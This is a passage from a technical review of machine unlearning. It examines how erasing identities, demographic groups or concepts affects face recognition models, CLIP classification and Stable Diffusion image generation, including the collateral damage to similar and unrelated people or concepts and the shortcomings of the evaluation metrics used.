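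The orthonormal frame, the team's most thorough method, did more damage, and the damage grew with the number of people erased. With 1,000 erased, the true match rate was 98.5% for retained people and 95.2% for untouched people. With 5,000 erased, the rates were 91.2% and 82.5%, so the system missed more than one in six true matches for untouched people. But the damage depended heavily on the network. On ViT-B, with 1,000 people erased, the frame lowered the untouched rate only from 98.7% to 98.6%.

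### Identification

A shift in scores that hardly affects verification can cause many gallery searches to fail, because searching needs a much stricter threshold. The gallery in this study held about 53,000 people when 1,000 were erased, including 50,000 added as distractors. At the strict setting, only one in 10,000 searches for someone not enrolled may return a match. If the comparisons were independent, the threshold could therefore allow only about one false match in 530 million comparisons.

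The table gives the percentage of searches that correctly identified the person at this setting.

| Method | iResNet-34, 1,000 erased: retained | untouched | iResNet-34, 5,000 erased: retained | untouched | ViT-B, 1,000 erased: retained | untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2 | 74.4 | 90.0 | 74.1 | 100.0 | 70.2 |
| Pairwise dispersion | 94.6 | 62.2 | 18.5 | 8.0 | 89.0 | 62.0 |
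| Hard dispersion | 93.3 | 64.9 | 91.2 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 59.7 |
| Centroid push | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| Extended CosFace | 95.1 | 68.3 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 98.5 | 65.7 |
| Orthonormal frame | 69.4 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 98.2 | 69.9 |

Erasing 1,000 people from iResNet-34 with the orthonormal frame lowered identification accuracy by about 20 points for both retained and untouched people. Hard dispersion raised accuracy by 3.1 points for retained people but lowered it by 9.5 points for untouched people, so testing only the retained group would suggest that the erasure had improved the system.

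The retained group's gain may come from the 40 extra rounds of training on those people. After the dispersion losses and extended CosFace, scores between photographs of the same retained person varied less, and the lowest of them rose. The extra training might have had this effect without any erasure, but the comparison includes no model that received only that training. The gain also did not appear on the transformers. ViT-B already identified every retained person, and hard dispersion lowered accuracy by 12.5 points for retained people and 10.5 points for untouched people. The orthonormal frame lowered it by only 1.8 and 0.3 points, which reversed the ranking of the two methods.

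Some of the strict results are erratic. Centroid push collapsed when the team erased 1,000 people but not when they erased 5,000, while pairwise dispersion did well with 1,000 and collapsed with 5,000. A few dozen of the highest-scoring strangers in the calibration set probably determine the strict threshold, so a few badly placed embeddings can sharply lower the identification rate for everybody. When the team allowed one false alarm per 100 searches instead, centroid push with 1,000 people erased identified 94.3% of retained people and 83.0% of untouched people. Hard dispersion still hurt untouched people at this looser setting. Their rate fell from 88.9% in the original model to 83.8%, while the rate for retained people rose from 97.9% to 99.2%.

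### Erased people who match one another

Some methods also made the system mistake erased people for one another. These rates are for iResNet-34 with 1,000 people erased, at a threshold meant to allow 0.01% false matches. On the photographs used for the erasure, two different erased people matched in 1.2% of comparisons after hard dispersion, 3.6% after pairwise dispersion and 26.5% after centroid push. On new photographs, the rates were 0.2%, 0.5% and 10.6%.

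Zakharov's plots suggest how this can happen. After dispersion, most embeddings of the erased people fell into overlapping regions with little structure, so embeddings of one person's photographs can land next to another's. For someone who asked a company to stop recognising them, this could be worse than being recognised correctly, because the system might match them to another erased person who is on a watchlist.

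Extended CosFace and the orthonormal frame avoided the problem, with rates that rounded to zero. With 5,000 people erased, the rate also rounded to zero for centroid push but rose to 5.4% for pairwise dispersion.

### CURE's results in two tests

A developer may not know which photographs show which person. In *CURE*, Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs no identity labels. It groups the embeddings of the photographs to be erased into clusters, moves each embedding towards the cluster farthest from its own, and trains the model to keep the embeddings of the other photographs where they were.

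The team erased 1,222 people from a model trained on 10,572. Accuracy at naming the person in a photograph fell from 80.9% to 6.9% for erased people, and from 87.1% to 47.3% for retained people. The method nevertheless came first on the team's own measure, the Unlearning Efficiency Score:

UES = ½ × (relative drop for erased people) − ½ × (relative drop for retained people)

For CURE, the relative drops are 0.915 and 0.457, which gives a score of 0.229. BadTeacher, a rival method, kept 67.2% accuracy on retained people but scored 0.199 because its accuracy on erased people was still 30.1%.

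This score weights the two groups equally, although the retained group had 454,230 photographs and the erased group had 36,393. If the accuracies cover all of these photographs, CURE removed almost seven correct answers about retained people for every one about erased people. The damage was barely visible on LFW, a standard verification test that uses pairs of faces, where accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.1%.

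CURE did badly in the Idiap comparison. Öztürk and colleagues found that after CURE erased 1,000 people, the model identified 13.7% of retained people and 14.5% of untouched people at the strict setting. It identified 30.9% of the erased people when the gallery entries came from the photographs used in the erasure, a higher rate than for either other group. With 5,000 people erased, it identified nobody at that setting.

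Part of this failure may come from the training settings. The Idiap team gave every method the same training budget instead of its published configuration, and the learning rate was ten times the one Shivam and colleagues used. But both teams found that CURE considerably harms recognition of retained people. They disagree about how much harm is acceptable and whether CURE achieves the erasure.

A method can also make a model worse at recognizing retained people without erasing anyone. After NegGrad+, a general unlearning method in the Idiap comparison, the true match rate for the people who were supposed to be erased rose from 91.2% to 99.8% on the photographs used for the erasure, while identification of retained people fell to 1.5%.

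### Does the damage concentrate on look-alikes?

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) reports that suppressing one identity lowered accuracy in one configuration by 0.03 percentage points on ordinary pairs and 0.16 points on pairs of similar-looking people. The people in those pairs resembled each other rather than the erased person, so the result does not show whether the erased person's look-alikes lose accuracy.

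Shivam and colleagues, Öztürk and colleagues, and Zakharov do not break down their results for untouched people by demographic group or by distance from the erased people. Their averages still give some idea of what could have happened to look-alikes. Two people count as look-alikes here if the original model would wrongly match their photographs when set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. With 1,000 erased and 1,000 untouched people, there are a million possible pairs. About 100 of those pairs should be look-alikes, so at most about 100 untouched people resemble an erased person this closely.

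In verification, untouched people lost 0.8 points on average after hard dispersion on iResNet-34. If the whole loss fell on those 100 people, each would lose about 8 points, so the verification results do not rule out severe damage to look-alikes.

The identification results are more informative. The orthonormal frame lowered accuracy for untouched people by 19.1 points on average. Assuming a similar number of searches per person, the average would fall by only about 10 points even if every search for those 100 people failed, so much of the damage must have reached people with no close look-alike among the erased.

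Zakharov also found clear evidence of damage without close resemblance. Mean average precision in the frontal-to-profile test fell by 12.8 points after hard dispersion on VGGFace2. Zakharov compared the people in that test with the targets, to make sure that no target also appeared in the galleries, and found no highly similar pairs. The test therefore can't show whether look-alikes suffer more.

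Both calculations use a strict definition of a look-alike. Damage could still increase gradually with similarity across the whole population, as the projection formula predicts, and the averages would not show it.

The studies also contain little data on false matches between bystanders, the kind of error that differs most between demographic groups. Öztürk and colleagues report that after 1,000 people were erased, scores between different retained people moved by no more than 0.003 on average for any method except CURE. But false matches come from the few highest scores, and an average can miss a change in those. Grother and colleagues write that most working systems keep one fixed threshold. If an erasure raises scores between strangers and the operator does not recalibrate the threshold, there would be more false matches, and these could fall mainly on demographic peers.

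NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) measures the false match rate for strangers paired in eight ways, from random pairs to pairs with the same country of birth, sex and age group. Researchers could run this test before and after an erasure to see whether the false match rate rises more among the erased people's demographic peers. For look-alikes, they could rank the people who weren't erased by their highest cosine similarity to any erased person in the original model, then compare the change in true match rate along that ranking. They would need to compare people whose own photographs originally matched about equally well, because someone already close to the match threshold loses matches more easily, even if they look nothing like the erased people.

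## When members of one demographic group are erased, which groups are affected?

Which groups are affected depends on what the developer removes. If the developer disables a group's label, such as "young woman", the model has to label young women as something else. If the developer deletes the data of many members of a group, the label stays, but the model has fewer examples of that group and gets worse at classifying its other members.

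### Three ways to forget young women

Haruna and colleagues tested the first case on the 19,962 photographs in CelebA's test set. CLIP compared each photograph with four prompts, such as "a photo of a young woman", and chose the closest. In this study, "old" only means that CelebA does not tag the person as young, so the old groups may include many middle-aged people. The team tried three ways of making CLIP forget young women, none of which involves any training:

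- Prompt erasure replaces the embedding of the "young woman" prompt with zeros, so CLIP never chooses it.
- Prompt reweighting does the same, but first mixes some of that embedding into the other three prompts, with more going to the most similar ones.
- The refusal vector method finds the direction from the average photograph of everyone else to the average photograph of a young woman, and projects it out of all photographs and prompts.

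The table gives the percentage of each group that ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP, labelled correctly. These percentages are calculated from the changes, averages and gaps in the study.

| Group | Original | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women (erased) | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Old women | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 25.9 |
| Young men | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
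| Old men | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 11.0 |

Prompt erasure gave similar results on the other two versions, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. Accuracy rose by 61 and 66 points for old women and by less than one point for young men. Haruna and colleagues conclude that forgetting redistributes people by gender rather than age. They attribute this to the similarities mentioned earlier, which were 0.945 between young and old women and 0.885 between young women and young men.

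### Why old women gained

Disabling a label can only change the classification of photographs that CLIP had given that label. Prompt erasure therefore cannot lower accuracy for the other groups, however similar they are to young women. How much accuracy each group gains depends on how often CLIP had misclassified its members as young women.

CLIP originally mislabelled about 1,420 of the 1,916 photographs of old women. Disabling "young woman" corrected about 1,360 of these errors, so nearly all of them had come from that label. CLIP had rarely labelled men as young women, so disabling the label could barely improve accuracy on men. If the developer disabled "old woman" instead, the similarity between young and old women would still be 0.945, but accuracy on young women could rise by at most 1.2 points because it was already 98.8%.

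The gain for old women also does not show how CLIP relabelled the young women. CLIP had to give each of their 10,331 photographs one of the three remaining labels, and the study does not report how many received each. CLIP may well have labelled most of them "old woman", but the similarities of 0.945 and 0.885 cannot confirm this, because they are similarities between photographs, whereas CLIP chooses a label by comparing a photograph with prompts.

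The count matters to anyone who relies on the labels. If CLIP labeled half of the young women "old woman", at most 26% of the photographs with that label would show old women, even though CLIP would now label 97% of old women correctly. Adding a "none of these" option would show how much of the mislabeling happens because CLIP is forced to choose one of the groups.

### What the fairness scores count

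To measure these shifts, Haruna and colleagues introduce a redistribution score, which is the average size of the change in accuracy across the groups that were not erased:

RS = (|Δ young men| + |Δ old women| + |Δ old men|) / 3

The redistribution score ignores the sign of each change, so it treats gains and losses in accuracy alike, even though a higher score is supposed to mean worse redistribution. On ViT-B/32, prompt erasure raised the average accuracy of the three groups from 54.5% to 78.6% and scores 24.0, entirely from gains. The refusal vector method has a better score of 21.5, almost entirely from losses, although it lowered that average to 33.1%.

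Another problem is that the study's parity gap, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups, includes the erased group. Prompt erasure is designed to bring accuracy on young women to zero, so the gap then equals the accuracy of the best remaining group. The team interprets the gap's rise from 73.0 to 97.0 points after erasure as a loss of fairness, but among the other three groups the gap fell from 66.7 to 51.5 points, and prompt reweighting reduced it to 21.6.

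Young women are still worse off, since CLIP now misdescribes every one of them. The parity gap combines that intended effect with the side effects on everyone else.

### Why men lost accuracy

Prompt reweighting lowered accuracy on young men, a group outside the target, by 14, 19 and 26 points in the three versions of CLIP. Mixing part of "young woman" into the "young man" prompt may make that prompt a worse match for men's faces, but the study does not test this.

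The refusal vector method harmed men even more. On ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by 30 points for young men and 34 for old men, compared with 34 for young women. On ViT-L/14, it fell by 39 points for young men and 41 for old men, but only 26 for young women. Accuracy for old women, the group closest to the target, did not fall in any version and rose by 16 points on ViT-L/14.

The removed direction probably explains this pattern. It runs from everyone else to young women, and about 80% of everyone else in the test set are men, so much of it is probably the difference between men and women. Projection removes an embedding's component along the direction whether that component is positive or negative, so men would lose information about their gender too. In one of the study's examples, an old man's face shifted towards "young woman". Old women would be less affected if they lie nearer the middle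 of the direction.

If this explanation is right, similarity to the target is a poor predictor of which groups this method harms. A developer would do better to check how far each group extends along the removed direction, on either side.

### Is perfect erasure impossible?

The refusal vector method left accuracy on young women at 64.3% or higher. Haruna and colleagues argue that no linear method could erase the group completely, because the average embeddings of young women and everyone else have a cosine similarity of 0.929. As noted earlier, though, the theorem they cite from *LEACE* requires only equal averages after the edit. Let d be the difference between the averages and v the arrow of length 1 in the same direction. Projecting out v leaves a difference of

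d − (d · v) v = 0

This works whatever the angle between the averages. *LEACE* lists mean projection, which removes the difference between averages in this way, among the earlier methods that can satisfy its condition. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards, as the CLIP study does, can make the averages differ again, but the rescaling causes that difference, not the angle.

An accuracy of 64.3% does not show that the erasure failed, either. A classifier that labels everyone a young woman would score 100% on young women without being able to recognise them. To test the erasure, the team would need to compare how often CLIP gives that label to young women and to everyone else.

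Haruna and colleagues also varied the strength of the projection, λ, and found that accuracy on young women started to recover when λ exceeded 1. They call this paradoxical, but algebra can explain it. If λ applies to both photographs and prompts, the projection multiplies the removed direction's contribution to each dot product by (1 − λ)². This factor is 0 at λ = 1 and returns to 1 at λ = 2, where every dot product is the same as before the edit.

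Because the averages must be equal, a linear method can erase young women perfectly only by making gender harder to recognize. After erasure, any linear score for gender must have the same average for young women as for everyone else, who are mostly men. If the score also has the same average for young and old women, men must have that average too, and the score no longer separates men from women. He et al. prove a similar conflict for any two statistically associated attributes.

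These results all come from one dataset and one erased group, which was the largest and the one CLIP recognised best. Erasing a small or poorly recognised group could have quite different effects. The team also did not test methods that retrain the model.

### When deletion requests come mostly from one group

People who ask a company to delete their data are unlikely to be a random sample of its users. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found wealthier and more educated people were more likely to make such requests. People may also coordinate their requests. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a romance writers' guild whose members vote to have all their novels removed from a language model.

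De Min and colleagues simulated the extreme case in which every request comes from one group. They trained image classifiers, deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of one group's training pictures, retrained from scratch and tested the new model on other pictures of the same group. The tasks were:

- CelebA: decide whether someone has blond hair, after deleting pictures of blond men, who made up 0.8% of the training data.
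- FairFace, a set of face photographs with age and ethnicity labels: predict a person's age band, after deleting pictures of African Americans aged 20 to 29.
- Waterbirds: tell waterbirds from landbirds, after deleting pictures of waterbirds on land.

The table gives accuracy on new pictures from the affected group, averaged over three runs. Reweighting is the team's remedy, explained below.

| Affected group | Share deleted | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting |
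|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 50% | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Blond men | 90% | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| African Americans aged 20–29 | 50% | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| African Americans aged 20–29 | 90% | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50% | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 90% | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 |

The losses for both groups of people are much larger than the variation between runs. The result for waterbirds at 50% is less certain, because the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points.

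These losses occurred because the retrained models had never seen the deleted pictures, not because an unlearning method was faulty. If retraining is the standard for unlearning, the harm doesn't count as collateral damage, even though members of the group who never asked for deletion get worse results. De Min and colleagues therefore propose a stricter goal of forgetting the deleted pictures while keeping each group's original accuracy.

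Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. On CelebA, it was 95.9% both before and after half of the blond men were deleted. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, their 6.2-point drop in accuracy changes the overall figure by only about 0.05 points.

Larger groups can lose less accuracy when some of their members are erased. When the team deleted non-blond women instead, their share of the CelebA training data fell from 44% to 7%, with only a mild loss of accuracy. But African Americans aged 20 to 29 are one of the larger groups in FairFace, and accuracy on them fell by 12.5 points when half of their pictures were deleted. FairFace has so many combinations of age and ethnicity that even a large group is a small part of the dataset.

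The main results do not include separate accuracies for blond women or non-blond men, so they cannot show whether the harm spreads to the deleted group's demographic peers.

Skewed deletion does not always do visible harm. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) deleted half of the data from either a privileged or an unprivileged group and reports no significant degradation, though it used small networks and tabular data rather than photographs. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) also tested deletion from minority and majority subgroups. Its proposed method's overall accuracy differed by at most one point between deleting 5% and 20%. As with CelebA, though, an overall figure could miss a loss in a small group.

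### Giving the remaining members more weight

The remedy is to use the group's remaining pictures more often during retraining. Each picture's weight is the group's original number of pictures divided by the number left. If half were erased, retraining uses each remaining picture twice as often, so the group keeps its original share of the training.

This fully restored accuracy on blond men and recovered most of the loss on FairFace when half the pictures had been deleted. It worked less well when 90% had been deleted, especially for waterbirds on land. That group started with only 56 training pictures, so about six were left, and repeating them mostly made the network memorise them.

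Reweighting also did not seem to undo the deletion. The original FairFace model scored 79.0% on the pictures that were later deleted, compared with 71.2% on new pictures of the same group, so it had probably memorised some of them. After retraining with reweighting, the model scored about the same on the deleted pictures (69.3%) as on the new ones (69.6%), as it should if it had never seen either.

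De Min and colleagues developed MIU for models that are too expensive to retrain. It adjusts the model so that its features contain less information about which group the deleted pictures came from, while preserving that information for the remaining pictures. After half of the pictures of blond men were deleted, reweighting raised accuracy on this group from 36.3% to 41.3% with MIU and from 35.9% to 43.0% with SCRUB, an older method, so most of the recovery seems to come from reweighting.

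Both MIU and reweighting require labels showing which group each person belongs to, and De Min and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be hard to obtain. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) extends the problem to chatbots that answer questions about pictures. One of its tests deletes half the data about men with right-wing political views, a group that a company would usually be unable to identify.

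### Unlearning as a way to reduce bias

Developers can also delete data to make a model treat groups more equally. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) tests this on a CelebA classifier that detects smiles. Its training data contained about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men, so the model could use gender as a clue. The researchers report that unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the gap between the model's smile prediction rates for men and women by 97%.

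However, test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, and random guessing would also treat men and women equally. The model was right on only 3.4% of the examples it was meant to forget. A model with no relevant knowledge would not be wrong that consistently, so gradient ascent seems to have reversed the answers rather than removed what the model knew.

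Gradient ascent still got the highest combined score in the study. That score gives forgetting, privacy and speed a weight of 1 each, but accuracy and fairness only 0.25 each.

The other methods kept more accuracy but had mixed effects on bias. SCRUB reduced the difference in predicted smiles by 58% and kept test accuracy at 91.0%, but it increased the difference in error rates between men and women by 71%. Retraining without the biased examples increased the difference in predicted smiles by 30% and barely changed the difference in error rates.

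The results were somewhat better for an artificial bias that the team created by adding a red patch to half of the bird pictures in another dataset. Training a small set of added weights reduced both measures of bias by 30%, but test accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.0%. The patch was a single visible clue unrelated to the bird's appearance, so removing it should do less damage than removing gender from a model of faces. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to limit the damage by making the model unlearn some of the examples to be forgotten more strongly than others.

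## How does damage in image generators vary with similarity to the erased concept?

Erasing a concept from an image generator usually does the most damage to the concepts closest to it. It also damages some distant ones, and a concept that the model already drew badly can get worse whichever concept is erased. Researchers test this by prompting for a concept by name before and after the erasure and counting how many of the pictures show it. Most of the tests below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator from 2022.

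### How ESD and UCE treat neighbours

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is one of the methods that retrain the generator to swap the target for a replacement concept. Bui and colleagues give a simplified formula for such methods. Training reduces

‖ε′(cₑ) − ε(cₜ)‖² + ‖ε′(cₙ) − ε(cₙ)‖²

where ε and ε′ are the noise predictions of the original and altered models, cₑ is the target's prompt, cₜ the replacement concept and cₙ a neutral prompt. If the target is "cat" and the replacement is an empty prompt, the left-hand term teaches the model to ignore the word "cat". The right-hand term keeps the response to the neutral prompt unchanged. Neither term protects tigers, so the damage to them depends on how much the updates for the two animals overlap.

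Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. It calculates new versions of the matrices that carry the prompt into the cross-attention layers. For a single target, the earlier method that UCE extends finds the matrix W′ that minimises

‖W′cₑ − Wcₜ‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Here W is the original matrix, cₑ and cₜ are the text embeddings of the target and the replacement, and λ sets how strongly the method resists change. Solving this gives the effect on a neighbour with embedding b:

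W′b − Wb = W(cₜ − cₑ) × (cₑ · b) / (λ + ‖cₑ‖²)

If all embeddings have length 1 and λ is small, the fraction is roughly the cosine similarity between the neighbour and the target. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 shifts about 80% as far as the target, in the same direction. UCE also penalises changes to a list of concepts to preserve, which protects the neighbours that the developer lists. But the formula covers only the signal that enters the image network. Later layers may absorb a small shift or turn it into a visibly different picture.

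### Look-alikes, artists and familiar pairs

For their EraseBench benchmark, Amara and colleagues erased one concept at a time with five methods and generated 10 pictures for each prompt. Two of the methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, also train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt.

| Method | Animals: target | Animals: look-alikes | Artists: target | Artists: similar styles | Familiar pairs: other half |
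|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

Every method damaged similar artists' styles more than look-alike animals. Erasing Claude Monet, for example, also removed much of Camille Pissarro's style. UCE did the least damage to similar concepts, partly because it erased less. After erasure, 41.8% of its pictures of the target animals were still recognisable. On artists, however, UCE erased the target about as well as MACE and kept 12 points more of the similar styles, so some methods do less damage for the same amount of erasure.

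The models also became much worse at drawing concepts from the same narrow category as the erased one (goldfish and guppies, for example, or lattes and espressos). The original model drew these neighbours correctly 92.1% of the time, which fell to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler.

Damage varies widely between neighbours of the same target, which these averages don't show. When UCE erased "goat", accuracy on bighorn sheep fell only from 99% to 96%, but accuracy on ordinary sheep fell from 99% to 37%. An attempted erasure can also harm neighbours without removing the target. After UCE was used to try to erase "seal", CLIP recognised seals in 74% of the pictures, up from 53%, while accuracy on sea lions fell from 94% to 79%.

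Erasing a concept can damage related concepts that look nothing like it. Erasing "lock" reduced accuracy on keys from 98% to 59% with ESD and to 30% with Receler. Locks and keys often appear together in pictures and captions, which may be why the model links them. Erasing "cup" did less damage to saucers, where accuracy fell from 87% to between 68% and 80%.

CLIP can recognise a neighbour even in a badly drawn picture, so the team also used a model trained on human ratings to score visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. In the test that erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE did the least damage by the CLIP measure, but its pictures were the most distorted of the three. Eleven people also compared pairs of pictures of concepts outside the target, and they preferred the quality of the original model's pictures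 to that of UCE's.

For the animal targets with published breakdowns, Amara and colleagues included two unrelated controls, a house and a hot-air balloon. Accuracy on both stayed at 100% with all five erasure methods. But the original model never got either one wrong, so this is little evidence of how erasure affects unrelated concepts that the model generates less reliably.

### How damage changes with distance

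Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested many more non-target concepts. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car", and generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 per model. They assessed the results with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures. If the target was "car", every kind of car counted as part of the target and everything else was meant to survive.

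Erasing "cup" lowered CLIP's accuracy on cups from 92% to between 8% and 10%, depending on the method. Accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91.2% to 47.4% with UCE, 45.1% with RECE (another method that edits the matrices directly), 43.3% with MACE and 41.5% with SPM, which adds small adapters to the model. Results were similar with the other three judges.

The team also plotted accuracy against distance from the target, measured by the cosine similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the two prompts and by the number of attributes that differ. By both measures, the concepts closest to the target lost the most accuracy. For example, after the team erased "blue couch", the altered models failed to draw a blue chair.

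However, the damage spread far beyond close neighbours. Average accuracy on everything except the target fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE, and to between 53.3% and 57.6% with the other five methods, a drop of 25 to 39 points. Making 8 of the 78 other objects impossible to draw and leaving the rest alone would have lowered the average by only about 9 points, so many objects with little resemblance to the target must have lost accuracy.

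This seems to conflict with the undamaged houses and balloons in EraseBench. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since a small disturbance could spoil an image of a "small red wooden bicycle" without affecting one of a "house". But simple prompts can also reveal damage to dissimilar concepts. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, erased one class at a time from a set of ten dissimilar classes, including a church, a golf ball and a chainsaw. With ESD, average accuracy on the other classes fell from 88% to 66%.

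The same study found much more damage to closely similar concepts. When ESD erased a breed of dog, a flower or a bird, average accuracy on the five most similar breeds or species was 21%, compared with usually above 90% in the original model. After ESD erased "German shepherd", accuracy was zero for the Malinois, a very similar breed, and 60% for the golden retriever. On a similarity scale based on CLIP, ESD began to damage other concepts at about 78% similarity to the erased one, and SPM only above 90%.

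Some failures depended on the words in a neighbour's name. After ESD or Receler erased "blanket flower", a prompt for the black-eyed Susan flower produced a girl with a black eye, and one for sweet William produced a man. The models had apparently lost the link between the full name and the flower, and drew what the separate words described instead.

### Damage that similarity does not explain

Saha and colleagues give examples of harm to objects unlike the target. After "green broccoli" was erased, the models could not draw a green handbag, which shares only its colour with the broccoli. After "large bed" was erased, they struggled to draw a red clock, which shares neither an attribute nor a category with the bed. These are individual pictures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

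The same study also measured how erasure affects whatever else the prompt mentions alongside the target. If a model has erased "couch" and someone asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant may turn blue. CLIP detected the target's attribute on the other object in 35.0% of the original model's pictures and in 52.1% to 61.1% after erasure.

Bui and colleagues looked for such exceptions by measuring how erasing each concept in a set affects every other one. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and devices. To find neighbours for each group's main concept, they generated 500 pictures of it and checked which other labels an image classifier ranked among the ten most likely. For the English springer, a spaniel, "Clumber spaniel" was in the top ten for 315 of the pictures and "Border collie" for 39.

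For each concept, they then measured the share of 500 pictures in which the classifier listed it among its top five guesses. The damage to concept j from erasing concept e is

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀ is this share in the original model and Gₑ the share after the erasure. Counting the top five guesses avoids penalising the generator when the classifier confuses two similar breeds, but it can also miss mild damage to a breed's distinctive features.

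The large losses were mostly in concepts similar to the erased one. Erasing "English springer" with an empty prompt as the replacement reduced that concept's share to zero and clearly damaged the other dog concepts, but left nearly all concepts in other groups unchanged. The exceptions were "bell cote", a small structure that holds a church bell, and "oboe". Both were damaged no matter what the team erased, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh and guns.

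Even before erasure, the model produced a recognisable bell cote or oboe in only about 60% to 80% of pictures, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, but with "bell cote" and "projector" as the vulnerable concepts. The vulnerability therefore seems to depend on how well a particular model has learnt a concept, rather than on anything specific to oboes. If many pictures of a concept are only just recognisable, even a small disturbance can make them unrecognisable, much as it can undo borderline matches in face recognition.

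Erasing one concept could also harm a second concept more than erasing the second harmed the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. How well the model had learnt each concept might help explain it.

In a larger test, the same team erased all 25 concepts at once with ESD and checked 25 neighbours and 50 less related concepts. Average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 61.2% on the neighbours and from 96.3% to 77.5% on the others. Accuracy was still 94.4% on neighbours of the dogs, which included a Chihuahua and a red fox, but only 33.4% on neighbours of the instruments and 21.6% on those of the devices. Being a neighbour increased the risk on average, but accuracy differed much more between groups of neighbours than between neighbours and the rest.

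### Why a close replacement can help

Bui and colleagues also tested whether the choice of replacement affects the damage. They erased the main concept in each of the five groups seven times, each time with a different replacement: a synonym, two related concepts, a general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. In all five groups, the related concepts preserved everything else best. Examples include replacing an English springer with a Clumber spaniel and a garbage truck with a moving van.

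The UCE formula helps explain this, because the shift in every neighbour is proportional to W(cₜ − cₑ) and so shrinks as the replacement gets closer to the target. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between target and replacement is 1.18 if their cosine is 0.3, but only 0.45 if it is 0.9. A close replacement probably helps retraining for a similar reason. To turn a springer into a Clumber spaniel, the model needs to change only what distinguishes the two breeds. If the replacement is an empty prompt, the model has to stop drawing a dog at all, which disturbs features that every breed shares.

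A replacement can also be too close to the erased concept. Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least, since a "waste collection vehicle" is still a garbage truck. General categories did not work well either, since replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed other breeds. Replacing a concept with an unrelated one did about as much damage as replacing it with an empty prompt.

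Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the team's own method, searches for a suitable replacement during training. It starts from the 100 entries in a word list that are closest to the target, and alternates between two steps:

- The search step favours candidates whose pictures differ from the target's, which rules out synonyms, and whose own pictures the erasure has disturbed most, which points to close neighbours. The result can be a blend of several candidates.
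- The training step moves the target towards this replacement and keeps the model's response to the replacement itself unchanged.

The team took the same ten dissimilar classes that Thakral and colleagues used, erased five at once, and measured how well the other five survived. The remaining classes were recognisable in 95.6% of pictures after erasure with AGE, 56.1% with ESD and 49.5% with UCE, compared with 97.6% for the original model. The erased classes were absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 95.7% of pictures with AGE, 88.9% with ESD and 100% with UCE.

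This test involved hardly any neighbours. The team had also chosen AGE's word list by comparing several lists on the same kind of task. The best list was the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the image collection that the test classes also come from. With a list of 3,000 common English words, accuracy on the classes that were not erased was only 85.4%. With a list of similar objects written by ChatGPT, the search replaced "church" with near-synonyms such as "chapel" and "shrine", and the erasure succeeded in just 41.8% of pictures overall.

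The experiment with 25 targets is a better test of neighbours, and AGE's advantage was less clear there:

| Method | Pictures without the target | Neighbours recognised | Less related concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 78.3 | 61.2 | 77.5 |
| AGE, common English words | 80.2 | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| AGE, hand-picked words | 68.6 | 91.1 | 92.1 |

With common English words, AGE was only slightly better than ESD on all three measures. With hand-picked words, it preserved neighbours much better but erased less. These words, such as "dog" and "instrument", were related to the targets, so they may overlap with the neighbours in the test.

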